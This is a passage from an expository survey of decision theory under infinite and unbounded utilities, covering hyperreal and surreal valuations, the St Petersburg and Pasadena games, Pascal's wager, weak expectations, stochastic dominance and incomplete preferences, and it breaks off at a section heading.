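Lists keep infinite and finite values in separate entries. An agent can instead put both on one extended number line. It can then assign salvation an infinite utility, halve that utility or add the value of a dollar to it, and compare the results. The symbol ∞ doesn't work for this, because ∞ + 1 and ∞/2 both equal ∞. The hyperreal numbers keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to a positive infinite hyperreal makes it larger and halving it makes it smaller.

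### Building an infinite number

Each hyperreal number is represented by an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω (omega). Arithmetic works place by place, so ω + 1 is 2, 3, 4, … and ω/2 is 0.5, 1, 1.5, …. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … represents 1/ω, which is infinitesimal (greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number).

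Comparisons also work place by place. ω is greater than 1,000 because its sequence is above 1,000 everywhere except in the first thousand places, and finitely many places never matter. But the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 0 in infinitely many places and 1 in infinitely many others, so this rule doesn't determine whether it equals 0 or 1. An ultrafilter settles such cases by classifying every set of places as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set of places. So 0, 1, 0, 1, … is the number 1 if the set of even places is large, and 0 otherwise.

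Many ultrafilters ignore finitely many places, but nobody can fully specify one. The proof that they exist uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. The ordinary laws of arithmetic hold whichever ultrafilter we use.

### Sums that run to ω

Ord sums an infinite series by treating its sequence of partial sums as a hyperreal number. The nth entry is the sum of the first n terms, so the result is in effect the sum up to term ω.

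| Series | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| 0 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + … | 1, 3, 6, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | 1 − 1/2^ω |

The last series has a standard sum of 1, and its hyperreal sum is infinitesimally less, a difference that can be rounded off. If each term is one period's welfare, the table also shows that an agent can take account of a single bad period in an infinitely good future, since 0, 1, 1, … is worth exactly one unit less than 1, 1, 1, ….

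Some infinite sums are much smaller than ω. A future with one unit of welfare in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none in between, is worth √ω, rounded down to a whole number. That is less than any positive real fraction of ω, even a millionth. Ord calls such values lesser infinities.

### Two values for the St Petersburg game

Each toss of the St Petersburg game contributes 1 to its expected utility. If we add these contributions toss by toss, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and the game is worth ω.

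Ord instead adds up the expected value by utility level. He multiplies each possible payoff 1, 2, 3 and so on by its probability, and adds the results in that order. Only the payoffs 2, 4, 8 and so on have nonzero probability, and each adds 1, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. The nth total is log₂(n), rounded down, so the game is worth log₂(ω), rounded down, which is an infinity smaller than ω.

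The choice of order can change what an agent should do. Suppose eternal life brings one unit of welfare a day and is therefore worth ω, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth ω/1,000,000. The agent should trade that chance for a ticket to the game if the game is worth ω, but should keep the chance if the game is worth about log₂(ω). On Ord's method, any positive real probability of eternal life is better than every gamble whose prizes are all finite.

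Summing by utility level has another drawback. Improving a prize moves it to a higher level, so the sum includes it later. The Petrograd game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game on every toss, so its prizes are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. By level 8, the St Petersburg total is 3, but the Petrograd total is only 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75, because the prize of 9 isn't included yet. By level 9, Petrograd is ahead at 3.875. Petrograd is behind at every power of 2 and ahead at every other level above 1. If the powers of 2 are a large set under the ultrafilter, the better game gets the lower value.

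Ord acknowledges a closely related problem with his method, which can't cleanly show that doubling every payoff doubles a prospect's value. He suggests arranging the states from worst to best and adding up their payoffs along the probability scale from 0 to 1. This gives Petrograd the higher value. He hopes that a method like this will make value proportional to both payoffs and probabilities.

No method of valuing the St Petersburg game can make its value scale with both prizes and probabilities and still count every improvement. Let V be the value of the game, and suppose a coin toss decides whether you get to play a version with doubled prizes. Doubling the prizes should double the value and the coin toss should halve it, so the toss should be worth V. But the toss gives nothing with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the original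 game without its 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, so it should be worth V − 1. A value that equals itself minus 1 behaves like ∞, which the hyperreals were meant to replace.

### Half a chance of heaven

Hyperreals do much better with Pascal's wager, where the prospects have finitely many outcomes. Suppose salvation is worth ω and God exists with probability p. Ignoring finite amounts, wagering outright is worth pω and tossing a coin to decide is worth pω/2, so wagering outright is better. This answers Hájek's objection that the two plans are equally good. The agent needs no separate tie-breaking rule, and it can still compare finite goods when two plans offer the same chance of salvation.

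However, some infinite prizes are now larger than others. If one God has probability 0.09 and offers ω, and another has probability 0.01 and offers 10ω, the second has the higher expected value. A third God who has probability one in a billion and offers ω² beats both. Pascal would have to specify how infinite salvation is, and his argument gives him no way to do that. Ord's method only values things that have finite parts, such as days. It assigns no number to an indivisible infinite good, though the hyperreals may well contain a suitable one.

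Continuity still fails for ordinary probabilities, since any positive real probability of salvation is worth more than a dollar. But if a dollar is worth 1, salvation is worth ω, and mixtures can have infinitesimal probabilities, then a gamble with a 1/ω probability of salvation is exactly as good as the dollar. Ord considers it reasonable either to give up continuity or to restate it to allow infinitesimal probabilities.

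Infinitesimal probabilities have other uses. The standard probability that a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses is zero, even though this outcome seems possible. Ord suggests a probability of about 1/2^ω instead. Leaving out the first toss would double this probability.

Someone could also resist Pascal by giving God's existence a probability of 1/ω, which would make the wager's expected gain finite. Pascal's second premise rules this out by requiring a real probability. An infinitesimal probability is also almost as hard to revise as a probability of zero. It stays infinitesimal after updating on any evidence that had a real, positive probability. Unlike zero, it can become substantial, but only after evidence whose own probability was infinitesimal.

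An agent with infinite hyperreal utilities and real probabilities is still infinity-obsessed. Ord accepts that this is true of his theory, and guesses that the answer lies in limits on how much morality demands, so that people may choose less than the best. Such limits might excuse someone who declines to sacrifice the present for an infinite future, but they are less help to Pascal, who is asking what would be best for himself.

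### What the method leaves open

Some sums depend on the ultrafilter. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. If the set of odd positions counts as large under the ultrafilter, the sum is (ω + 1)/2, and otherwise it is −ω/2. A future with this welfare stream is therefore infinitely good on some ultrafilters and infinitely bad on others. To handle such cases, Ord calls a claim about a sum determinately true only if it holds on every ultrafilter. It is indeterminate whether this future is better than nothing, but adding 7 units to one period determinately makes it 7 units better.

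The choice of ω as the stopping point is also arbitrary. Stopping at 2ω would cover every finite term as well, and 1 + 1 + 1 + … would then equal 2ω. This could change whether an agent prefers the stream to an indivisible good it already values at 1.5ω, though it wouldn't affect the comparison with 2 + 2 + 2 + …, whose value would double too. Ord says we currently lack a principled reason for using ω, though we might choose it by convention, as people once chose a platinum rod to define the metre.

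The method also can't directly sum the hyperreals it produces from sums of real numbers. Suppose each period of history contains welfare worth ω, perhaps because space is infinite. Multiplying ω by the number of periods gives a total of ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, 7, … has running totals 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so its value is also ω², even though its welfare is finite, and so lower, in every period. An agent that cares about both infinite space and infinite time needs another rule for combining them.

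Summing welfare across space is harder, because the sum needs a starting point. Suppose there is an endless row of planets numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, where the planets with positive numbers have welfare 1 and all the others have welfare −1. If we start at planet 0 and work outwards equally in both directions, the total is always −1. If we start at planet 10, it settles at 19. Whether the world is good or bad overall depends on where we start, and we have no physical reason to prefer one planet. Summing over time is easier if time has a first period, or if the agent counts from the present.

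### Incomplete or impossible to describe

Ord's method depends on the ultrafilter, and a similar problem affects any method for streams of welfare that satisfies both the Pareto principle and finite anonymity, a weak form of impartiality that covers only rearrangements of finitely many periods.

Hyperreal sums satisfy both. If we rank one stream above another only when its sum is higher on every ultrafilter, some pairs go unranked, such as 1, −2, 3, −4, … and a stream of zeros. If we pick one ultrafilter, every pair is ranked, but nobody can fully specify the ranking.

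Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proves that any ranking that meets both conditions is either incomplete or has no explicit description. He shows that a complete ranking would yield a division of the infinite sets of whole numbers into two classes, such that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both. The existence of such a division requires the axiom of choice.

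William Zame had reached a similar conclusion in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to one of his theorems in a correction with the same title, but the counterexample doesn't affect the core of the paper.

A programmer designing an artificial agent would face the same choice, between a rule that leaves some pairs of infinite futures unranked and one that violates one of the two conditions. No program could implement a complete ranking that satisfies both conditions, since its code would be an explicit description of that ranking.

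### Surreal numbers

In John Conway's surreal numbers, ω is less arbitrary, because it is the simplest number greater than every whole number and defining it requires no ultrafilter. Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, as the simplest number above everything in the first set and below everything in the second. When the second set is empty, the result is 0 if the first set is also empty, 1 if it contains only 0, and ω if it contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The construction then continues to numbers such as ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω.

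In *Surreal Decisions* (2021), Chen and Rubio argue that surreal numbers provide a firm foundation for decisions about infinite values. They prove a counterpart of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal, and show that their theory respects dominance reasoning even when values are infinite. On their theory, wagering for God is also better than tossing a coin to decide whether to do so, because half of the infinite surreal number ω is less than ω.

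Their theory covers only finitely many states, so it doesn't apply to the St Petersburg game. Surreal numbers help with the arbitrariness of ω, but they don't replace Ord's method of summing an infinite series. He mentions a surreal version of his method as a possible next step.

With surreals, as with hyperreals, salvation and one extra happy day are still worth more than salvation alone.

### Infinitesimals and tiers

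For prospects with finitely many outcomes and real probabilities, these number systems represent no preferences that lists cannot. An agent that maximises hyperreal expected utility over such prospects satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so by Hausner's theorem, lexicographically ordered lists of real numbers can represent its preferences. With two tiers, the list (a, b) becomes aω + b, so the warehouse robot's east route has a value of −0.001ω + 79.92. With hyperreals instead of lists, the robot would still give up any number of parcels for a tiny reduction in risk.

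A similar translation works for beliefs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, keep utilities real and make some events infinitely less likely than others. They start from a problem with events of probability zero. An agent that is certain a die won't land on an edge is indifferent between two bets that differ only in what they pay if it does, even if one pays more. Giving that event a small real probability would fix this, but the agent would then have to trade off payoffs on edges against payoffs on faces at some finite rate. In game theory, a player may be sure of what an opponent will do and still not want to ignore the opponent's other possible moves.

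Blume and colleagues require continuity only for options that differ in a single state. The agent then has one real-valued utility function and a list of probability distributions. In their example, the first distribution gives each face of the die a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the 12 edges a probability of 1/12. The agent compares two bets by expected utility under the first distribution and uses the second to break ties.

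Suppose one bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and another pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If v is above 1, even by a billionth, the agent prefers the first bet. Otherwise it prefers the second. No value of v makes the bets equally good, which violates continuity. Blume and colleagues prove that a single probability distribution with infinitesimals can represent the same preferences. Here, it can be a weighted average of the two distributions, with a weight of 1 − ε on the first and an infinitesimal weight ε on the second. At v = 1, the second bet is better by exactly ε.

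In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern (2018) treats two representations of belief as equivalent if they rank all real-valued bets in the same order. When there are finitely many states, every list of probability distributions is equivalent to a single distribution with infinitesimals, and vice versa. For example, a list of three distributions can be combined into one by giving them the weights 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε², in that order, where ε is any positive infinitesimal.

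With infinitely many states, every list still has an infinitesimal equivalent, but some infinitesimal distributions have no equivalent list. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with every number equally likely. If each has probability ε, a bet that wins on five of the numbers is better than a bet that wins on four, as it should be. In an equivalent list, the first distribution to give any single number a positive probability would have to give every number the same probability. But however small that real probability was, the total over enough numbers would be more than 1.

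Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, construct infinitesimal probabilities for such lotteries from finite samples. In a fair lottery, the probability of an event depends on its share of each finite set of tickets, and an ultrafilter combines these shares into one hyperreal. Every ticket then has the same positive probability. The probabilities depend on the choice of ultrafilter. Brickhill and Horsten prove that these probabilities can also be ordered lexicographically, even though the degrees of smallness can continue downwards without end. This doesn't contradict Halpern's example, which concerns lists of ordinary probability distributions.

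### Ignoring infinitely small differences

Lexicographic agents and ordinary hyperreal agents both use lower tiers to break ties. Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* proposes an agent that leaves such ties unbroken. The agent has hyperreal utilities and real probabilities, and it prefers one option to another only if the difference between them isn't infinitely small compared with the better option's value. For positive utilities x and y, it counts x as larger only if (x − y)/x is at least some positive real number.

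Lehmann compares two lotteries that offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii. Losers get nothing in the first and a copy of their favorite magazine in the second. Independence requires anyone who prefers the magazine to nothing to prefer the second lottery. Lehmann thinks a reasonable person might consider only the holiday and be indifferent between the lotteries. Such a person could compare Hawaii with Paris at length, find them equally good, and remain indifferent if a magazine were added to one of the options.

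Lehmann's agent satisfies weaker versions of independence and continuity. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C, unless C is so much better than A that the difference between A and B becomes insignificant. Lehmann proves that, when finitely many basic prospects generate all the others, the agents that satisfy his axioms are exactly those that maximise a hyperreal utility in this way.

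This approach gives Pascal both properties he wanted. Salvation plus a dollar is worth ω + 1, which the agent treats as equal to ω because the relative difference, 1/(ω + 1), is infinitesimal. A coin toss for salvation is worth ω/2, and its relative difference from ω is 1/2, so the agent prefers certain salvation.

The drawback is that the agent stops caring about finite goods whenever it has a real chance of an infinite one. Suppose two options each offer a 10 per cent chance of an infinite good worth ω, and the first also saves a million lives if the infinite good doesn't come about. At one unit per life, the first option is worth 0.1ω + 900,000 and the second 0.1ω. The agent is indifferent between them, although the first is better with probability 0.9 and never worse. A lexicographic agent would choose the first option in this case.

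The agent's choices also depend on the zero point of the utility scale. It prefers 2ε to ε, but if we add 1 to both utilities, it becomes indifferent between them. Lehmann notes that people's choices show a similar asymmetry between gains and losses, though he leaves open whether his theory is a realistic model of those choices.

He also derives a version of the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible result. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of −1, −ε and −ε², from worst to best. A coin toss between the worst and the middle outcome has an expected utility of −(1 + ε)/2, and one between the worst and the best has an expected utility of −(1 + ε²)/2. The difference is infinitesimal, so the agent treats the two tosses as equal, but it prefers either to a 60 per cent chance of the worst outcome.

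### A sure life worth one ticket

Russell and Isaacs argued that no sure outcome could be exactly as good as a ticket to the St Petersburg game, whatever kind of numbers measure value, but Ord's theory implies that some sure outcomes are exactly as good as a ticket.

Ord discusses the physicist Freeman Dyson's scheme for living forever on a finite amount of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods between equal stretches of activity. In a simple version, someone is awake only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each waking day is worth one unit. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, the same as for the St Petersburg game summed by utility level. On Ord's theory, this life and a ticket to the game therefore have the same value.

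But the life contains infinitely many good days and the ticket always pays a finite prize, so anyone who trades the life for the ticket is certain to regret it. If we remove one of the waking days, the theory even ranks the ticket above the life, which violates statewise dominance. Summing the game by tosses doesn't help, because the ticket would then be worth ω, the same as an endless life in which every day is good.

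Ord accepts that this is a drawback. He considers avoiding it by denying that a sure outcome can have a value such as log₂(ω), which would rank the game above every finite outcome and below every infinite one. But his own method gives such values to sparse futures, and he wants a single theory for gambles, time and space. His best guess is that in infinite cases we must abandon the principle that a prospect is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. He adds that similar dominance arguments are already known to fail in such cases.

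Russell and Isaacs can keep that principle but must give up the idea that every prospect has a value. An agent that follows their view can't price a ticket and then use the price in further calculations. If it also accepts their countable sure-thing principle, it must give up unbounded preferences like Methuselah's.

Ord's loss seems the more serious of the two for an agent that has to trade. A prospect's value is supposed to determine which sure goods the agent would accept in exchange for it, and an agent that used the hyperreal value of the St Petersburg game would accept exchanges that are certain to leave it worse off.

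## Comparing options without giving each one a value

An agent needs to know which of its options is better, and it can sometimes know that without knowing what either is worth. For example, the Petrograd game is better than the St Petersburg game because it pays one unit more in every outcome, and an agent can see this without assigning a value to either game. Some theories built on comparisons are meant to rank every pair of options, while others leave some pairs unranked.

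### Adding up the differences

Colyvan's relative expectation theory, unlike expected utility theory, subtracts the options' utilities in each state s before adding anything up. To compare A with B, the agent calculates

Σ P(s) × (u(A, s) − u(B, s)).

If the sum is positive, A is better. For Petrograd and St Petersburg, played with the same coin, it is

1/2 × (3 − 2) + 1/4 × (5 − 4) + 1/8 × (9 − 8) + … = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

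Petrograd is therefore better by one unit. The altered Petrograd game, which pays one unit less than St Petersburg if the first heads comes on toss 100, is better by 1 − 1/2⁹⁹. Altadena beats Pasadena by 1, although neither has an expected utility. If both options have finite expected utilities, the sum is the difference between those utilities, so the theory agrees with standard expected utility theory wherever states don't depend on the choice.

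Comparing options by summing the probability-weighted differences between their payoffs in each state does not always produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two games, devised by Martin Peterson, that show this. Leningrad pays the St Petersburg prizes, plus a ticket for another St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on the third toss. Leningradskij gives the bonus ticket if the first heads comes on the second toss instead, which is twice as likely. Leningradskij is plainly better, but the difference between the payoffs is +∞ in one state and −∞ in another, so the sum is undefined.

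Meacham points out in *Difference Minimizing Theory* that the sum is also undefined if Altadena and Pasadena use different coins. Each result of one coin then pairs with infinitely many results of the other, and the positive and negative differences both add up to infinity. It seems absurd that a second coin should matter. Summing differences state by state also can't handle choices that affect the probabilities of the states, which ordinary expected utility theory handles easily.

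Meacham's remedy is to match payoffs by rank instead of by state. The agent arranges each option's payoffs from worst to best along a probability scale from 0 to 1 and measures the difference between the options at each point. The coins no longer affect the comparison, and Altadena is again better by 1. Leningradskij is also better, by an infinite amount, if the bonus game's prizes count as ordinary payoffs.

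In one of his examples, a friend is about to toss a coin. A small bet wins you 1 unit on tails and loses you 1 on heads, and a big bet wins or loses 2. If you take the big bet, the friend switches to a coin that lands tails two times in three. Otherwise the coin is fair. From 0 to 1/3 on the scale, the big bet pays −2 and the small one −1. From 1/3 to 1/2 they pay 2 and −1, and from 1/2 to 1 they pay 2 and 1. The average difference is 1/3 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 2/3 in favour of the big bet, which equals the difference between the bets' ordinary expected utilities.

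Lin still wastes $50 on a trip to swap St Petersburg tickets, because Meacham's method ranks a second ticket plus $100 above her own by exactly 100.

### Averages over many plays

Subtraction doesn't help an agent choose between playing the Pasadena game and doing nothing, because the difference between them is the Pasadena game itself. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, proposes valuing a single play by the average payoff over many plays. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, state the definition precisely. A number v is the weak expectation of a game if, for any margin of error, the probability that the average payoff over n independent plays falls within that margin of v approaches 1 as n grows.

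A game has a finite weak expectation exactly when it meets two conditions. First, very large gains and losses must be rare enough that x times the probability of gaining or losing more than x approaches zero as x grows. Second, the expected value calculated by ignoring gains and losses larger than n must approach a limit as n grows, and this limit is the weak expectation.

The Pasadena game passes this test. Its payoff on toss n has size 2ⁿ/n, and from the second toss on, the chance of a payoff of larger size is 1/2ⁿ. The product of the two is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Adding the payoffs in order of size, each weighted by its probability, gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69. The game's long-run behavior is therefore a reason to prefer this order of summation.

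It matters that the player fixes the number of plays in advance. Sprenger and Heesen explain in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that, with probability 1, the running average will at some point exceed any number you name and at another point fall below it. A player who can stop whenever she likes can therefore almost certainly make a profit at any price per play. If the number of plays is fixed, anyone who pays noticeably more than 0.69 per play will very probably lose money.

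Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument for 0.69 relies too heavily on "very probably", which lets the agent disregard whatever happens in the few remaining cases. An agent that may disregard improbable results could disregard only the worst ones, which makes the averaged game infinitely good, or only the best ones, which makes it infinitely bad. Disregarding the best and worst results evenly would avoid this, but they reply that doing so assumes the privileged order the argument was meant to establish.

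They do find a role for weak expectations if utility is bounded. Suppose several people have different utility functions for money, all continuous, bounded and increasing. As the number of plays grows, they all come to value the average payoff of the Pasadena game at about $0.69. They can still disagree about a single play, for which bounded utility already gives an ordinary expected value. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

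Many games have no weak expectation. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of a prize larger than 2ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ, so 2ⁿ times that chance stays at 1 instead of shrinking. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game pays 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/12, −5 with probability 1/20, and so on. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the same series as the Pasadena game, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, but the chance of a gain or loss larger than n is 1/n, so n times that chance also stays at 1.

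Vallentyne and Lauwers combine weak expectations with relative expectation theory, so that an agent can compare two options by the weak expectation of the difference between them. For example, a game that pays the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff on the same tosses has no weak expectation, and relative expectation theory can't compare it with plain St Petersburg. But the difference between the two is a Pasadena game, so the combined theory ranks the new game higher by 0.69. Vallentyne and Lauwers acknowledge that even the combined theory leaves some options incomparable.

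### How far stochastic dominance reaches

Stochastic dominance compares the chances of reaching each level of value, so it doesn't need expectations. It ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg and Altadena above Pasadena, whichever coins are used, but it doesn't rank the altered Petrograd game above St Petersburg. It also doesn't rank either of Peterson's games, Leningrad and Leningradskij, above the other. The chance of getting at least 10 units is 1/4 in Leningrad and 3/16 in Leningradskij, but Leningradskij gives better chances of reaching higher levels.

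Stochastic dominance seems to permit any attitude to risk. Neither a sure unit of value nor an even chance of ten units dominates the other, even if we replace ten with a million. Tarsney argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that this changes once we account for how little agents know about the rest of the world.

Suppose an agent cares about the total value in the world, which is the result of its choice plus some independent background amount B. It can take a sure gain of 1, or a gamble that yields V with probability p and nothing otherwise. The gamble gives at least as high a chance of reaching every total t if

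p × P(t − V ≤ B < t − 1) ≥ (1 − p) × P(t − 1 ≤ B < t).

The left side is the chance that the total reaches t only because the agent took the gamble and won. The right side is the chance that it misses t only because the agent took the gamble and lost. When p is 1/2 and V is 10, the condition requires any nine-unit range of background values to be at least as probable as the one-unit range just above it. This holds if the agent's uncertainty about the background value is wide enough and tails off slowly enough. Stochastic dominance then requires the agent to take the gamble, as expected utility does.

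This condition is much harder for a long shot to meet, because the left side can never be larger than p, however large V is. If p is one in 10 quadrillion, as in Pascal's mugging, the gamble can dominate only if no single unit of background value has a probability of more than about one in 10 quadrillion. Tarsney concludes that stochastic dominance can require sensible risks while leaving Pascalian ones optional. But which risks it requires depends on how uncertain the agent is about the background. An agent that is unsure about the welfare of everyone who ever lived may be uncertain enough that dominance requires Pascalian risks too. Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley relies on uncertainty of this kind.

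### Repairing the definition

The usual definition of stochastic dominance goes wrong when real numbers can't represent the values of outcomes. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, describes Inga, who wants good coffee and a calm place to write, and can't rank either one above the other. She has a choice of two cafés:

| Outcome | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Good coffee and calm | 2/3 | 1/3 |
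| Good coffee only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Calm only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

For each outcome in the table, the Percolator offers at least as high a chance as Quixote's of something at least as good. For instance, the chance of doing at least as well as "good coffee only" is 2/3 at both cafés. So the Percolator dominates by the usual definition. But it is the only café where Inga might get neither, and if that would be bad enough, she should go to Quixote's.

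The definition leaves out standards that don't correspond to any single outcome. One such standard is getting coffee or calm or both, which Inga has a 2/3 chance of meeting at the Percolator and a chance of 1 at Quixote's. So we could require that, for every set of outcomes that is closed upwards, the better option has at least as high a chance of producing an outcome in that set. A set is closed upwards if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good.

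That works for Inga but not for everyone who ranks values in tiers. Lexy, for example, cares infinitely more about love than money. Whatever she does, the amount of love in her life is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and there is a $100 bill on the ground. If she picks it up, her chance of doing at least as well as "love of 0.4 and $100" is 0.6. If she leaves it, her chance is also 0.6, because any amount of love above 0.4 is enough without the money and the chance of exactly 0.4 is zero. The two options are equally likely to land in any upward-closed set, so under the improved definition, leaving the money is at least as good as taking it.

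Under Russell's final definition, A dominates B if we can pair their outcomes, without changing either option's probabilities, so that A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every pair. Pairing outcomes with equal amounts of love shows that taking the money dominates leaving it, and no pairing shows the reverse. For real-valued outcomes, this definition agrees with the old one. It also agrees with the version that uses upward-closed sets whenever the possible outcomes can be listed one by one, as in Inga's case. A theory with tiers or incomparable goods can therefore keep stochastic dominance if it uses the corrected definition.

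### What symmetry settles

Goodsell reaches much stronger conclusions by adding the symmetry principles mentioned earlier to stochastic dominance. Under these principles, shifting or stretching all the payoffs preserves the ranking of prospects, and changing their signs reverses it. The idea is that only the relative distances between outcomes should matter. Goodsell also assumes independence, a complete and transitive ranking of all prospects, and ordinary expected utilities for prospects with finitely many outcomes.

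The alternating St Petersburg game pays −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The series for its expected utility, −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …, has no sum, and the game has no weak expectation either. But the game can also be described in terms of itself. It pays −2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise it pays what the same game would pay with every payoff multiplied by −2.

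Suppose the game, A, is better than a sure −1/2. Multiplying its payoffs by −2 reverses the order, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure 1. By independence, A is then worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, and this contradicts the supposition. Supposing that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. Since the ranking is complete, A must be as good as −1/2.

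Symmetry also gives a value of 0 to any game that is its own mirror image, such as one where the player is equally likely to win or lose each St Petersburg prize. Colyvan's rule follows from the principles whenever the difference between two options takes only finitely many values. It follows in general if the agent also accepts a mild continuity principle, which says that a ranking that holds throughout a sequence of prospects also holds at their limit, with convergence measured by average difference. With this principle, Pasadena and Arroyo are both worth the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the theory covers a game that weak expectations do not cover.

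The principles even give a value to the gamble in Christiano's second impossibility proof, which pays 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Reversing the signs of the alternating game gives 2, −4, 8, −16, …, which is worth 1/2. Christiano's gamble pays 1 less than this on odd tosses, which have a total probability of 2/3, and 2 more on even tosses, which have a total probability of 1/3. These differences cancel out, so his gamble is also worth 1/2. Goodsell's theory avoids Christiano's contradiction because, under it, an infinite mixture of equally good parts need not be as good as the parts.

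That is a lot to deny. An agent that follows the theory must also give up continuity for prospects in general, because it ranks the St Petersburg game above every possible outcome. It will have regrets like Lin's, too. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) accepts these consequences because capping utility seems worse, and proves that the symmetry principles and the other axioms are jointly consistent.

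The coin toss for doubled St Petersburg prizes was an obstacle for hyperreal values, but it causes no contradiction here because the theory doesn't give the game a value that could be halved or doubled. But the theory assumes an outcome for every real number, so an agent that follows it is as reckless as any expected-value agent with unlimited utility.

The completeness assumption brings back another problem, because Goodsell's proof shows that a complete ranking exists but doesn't provide one. Luc Lauwers, whose theorem on streams of welfare came up in connection with hyperreals, has shown that any complete ranking meeting the basic axioms must depend on non-constructive assumptions like this. The symmetry principles determine the value of some troublesome games, but nobody can write down a rule that ranks them all.

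### Gaps in preference

An agent could instead have a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it doesn't prefer either one and isn't indifferent between them. The person in an earlier example who couldn't rank a hike against a show had such a gap.

An agent with a gap and an indifferent agent might both say they have no preference when asked to choose. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one of the options slightly. Suppose the person prefers a hike with a free sticker to a hike without one. If they were indifferent between the plain hike and the show, then by transitivity they would prefer the hike with the sticker to the show. If they still have no preference between the two, they have a gap. The test only works if the improvement is one that they notice and care about.

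Preferences with gaps can still have a precise structure. Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a general representation theorem in 2004. For finitely many outcomes, preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every function in the set.

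We also assume that every prospect is at least as good as itself. Continuity means that if a preference holds for a series of mixtures whose proportions approach a limit, it also holds at the limit. The agent strictly prefers A to B if every function gives A at least as high an expected value as B and at least one gives it a higher one. It is indifferent only if every function gives them equal expected values. If one function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher, the agent has a preference gap.

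Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that the theorem can be extended to infinite sets of outcomes if each prospect has only finitely many possible results. With a suitably adapted continuity condition, it holds when the set of all outcomes is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It fails for every larger set, such as one with an outcome for each real number, because some preferences then satisfy the axioms but cannot be represented by any set of utility functions. Where the theorem holds, the utility functions can be unbounded. Leonetti also shows that a stronger continuity condition corresponds to sets of bounded functions.

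Two functions are enough for the hike and the show:

| Outcome | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Hike | 8 | 4 |
| Hike with sticker | 9 | 5 |
| Show | 4 | 8 |

Function 1 ranks the hike above the show and function 2 ranks it below, with or without the sticker, so there is a gap. But the agent can still compare some options that involve both. It prefers a sure hike to a 40 per cent chance of the show, because the hike scores 8 against 1.6 on function 1 and 4 against 3.2 on function 2. The gap appears when the chance of the show rises above 50 per cent. The agent has a range of exchange rates instead of a single one, with a show worth between half a hike and two hikes. This answers the worry that assigning utilities to a monk's life and a libertine's means inventing an exact rate between them.

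The functions can also assign the same value to a gamble when they assign different values to each of its results. In the earlier pair of coin tosses between a hike and a show, both functions value the toss that includes the sticker at 6.5 and the other at 6, so the agent prefers the toss with the sticker, as stochastic dominance requires.

### Unanimous recklessness

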